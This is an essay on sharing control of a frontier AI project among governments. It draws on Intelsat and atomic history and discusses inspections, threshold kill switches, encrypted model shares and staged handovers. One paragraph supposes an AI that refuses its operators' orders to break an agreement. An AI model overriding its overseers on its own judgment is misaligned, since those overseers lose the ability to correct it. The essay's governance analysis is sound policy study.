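In 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to continue their full collaboration on atomic energy after the war. Two years later Congress passed a law that cut Britain off. Britain recovered by building its own bomb, which it tested in 1952, but a country that fell behind in AI might not get six years to catch up.

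The problem was easier for Intelsat because everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the United States gave up little by promising better terms later. If an American lead in AI kept growing, the United States would give up more each year by keeping the same promise.

States sometimes keep promises that nobody could force them to keep, because their courts insist or their voters would be ashamed. An AI that several governments built and inspected together might also help by refusing orders to break their agreement, if it kept its original goals as reliably as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think possible. But it might uphold a bad agreement just as reliably, and engineers don't yet know how to build such an AI.

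### Inspections, shared keys and stages

Inspections can reveal a broken promise while *P* is still large. MacAskill would require oversight of any training run outside the project that used more than 10²⁷ calculations. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest checking where chips are and using AI to help inspect data centres. A large data centre is hard to hide because it uses so much power and gives off so much heat, but inspectors could easily miss a better algorithm.

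A warning is useful only if somebody acts on it. North Korea gave a clear warning when it expelled nuclear inspectors in December 2002, but other countries did not stop it from testing a bomb in 2006.

Shared control of the computers would let other countries act without going to war. MacAskill would put half the project's computing power outside the United States and give the leaders of each founding country a kill switch for the data centres. He would also encrypt the trained model and divide it among the nine founding countries, so that six would have to agree to unlock it.

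Bostrom suggests a switch that no single country could use alone. Each of *M* countries would regularly send a signed message to the data centres, which would keep running only if they received at least *N* of them. To stop the machines,

M − N + 1

countries would have to withhold their messages. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, it would take six of them. If the minimum were seven, three would be enough. A lower minimum protects the project from one nervous government, and a higher one protects small countries better.

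The United States could still send soldiers into the data centres on its own soil and have engineers remove the switch. The model also has to be unlocked wherever it runs, and somebody there might copy it. But the United States would lose the half of the computing power that was abroad, so *P* would not fall to zero. Shared control therefore works best against a country that isn't yet sure it can win with what it has at home.

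Power could also change hands in stages. An American company, COMSAT, managed Intelsat's satellites at first, but the 1973 agreement brought in an international director general to supervise it and ended its contract after six years. An AI project could tie each stage to its progress rather than to a date. For example, it might have to finish a data centre in Japan before it began training a much larger model. The leader would then gain less by cheating at any one stage, unless one new model was enough to make it dominant.

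### What sharing would cost a democratic leader

Intelsat's members signed their first agreement two years after the American law that began the process, which Forethought considers fast. If the United States stopped to negotiate, it could lose its lead of a few months before anyone signed, so people who fear a Chinese victory would have good reason to object. MacAskill also worries that a shared project would be more bureaucratic, and that its mistakes could lead to losing control of the AI.

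Security might suffer too. Bostrom doubts that a project with staff from all over the world could keep its secrets. The physicist Klaus Fuchs went to Los Alamos with the British delegation and gave the design of the bomb to the Soviet Union. But Theodore Hall, who was born in New York, also gave the design to the Soviets, so an all-American staff would not have kept the secret either.

Allies could slow the project, but they could also speed it up by paying part of the cost, sending researchers and guaranteeing a supply of chips. The United States could keep working during the talks, as COMSAT did when it ordered Intelsat's first satellite before anyone signed. Speed and security are therefore much stronger reasons to exclude 190 countries than to exclude the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies already supply the project. But most of the people who need protection live outside these allied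 countries.

### What governments and companies had accepted by late 2026

By late 2026, no government had publicly agreed to share control of a frontier AI project. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement limits what AI may do but provides for no inspections. In July 2025 China proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. That September the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the United Nations that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally.

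The Trump administration's actions in 2026, such as the June order to Anthropic and the November rule on chips, mostly kept Americans in control. Its task force on superintelligence could still recommend a different approach in February 2027.

The companies have preferred promises they can interpret themselves, such as the voluntary accord their leaders signed in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI's 2018 charter made an unusual promise: if another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. But OpenAI itself would decide when that had happened, and no foreign government would have a say.
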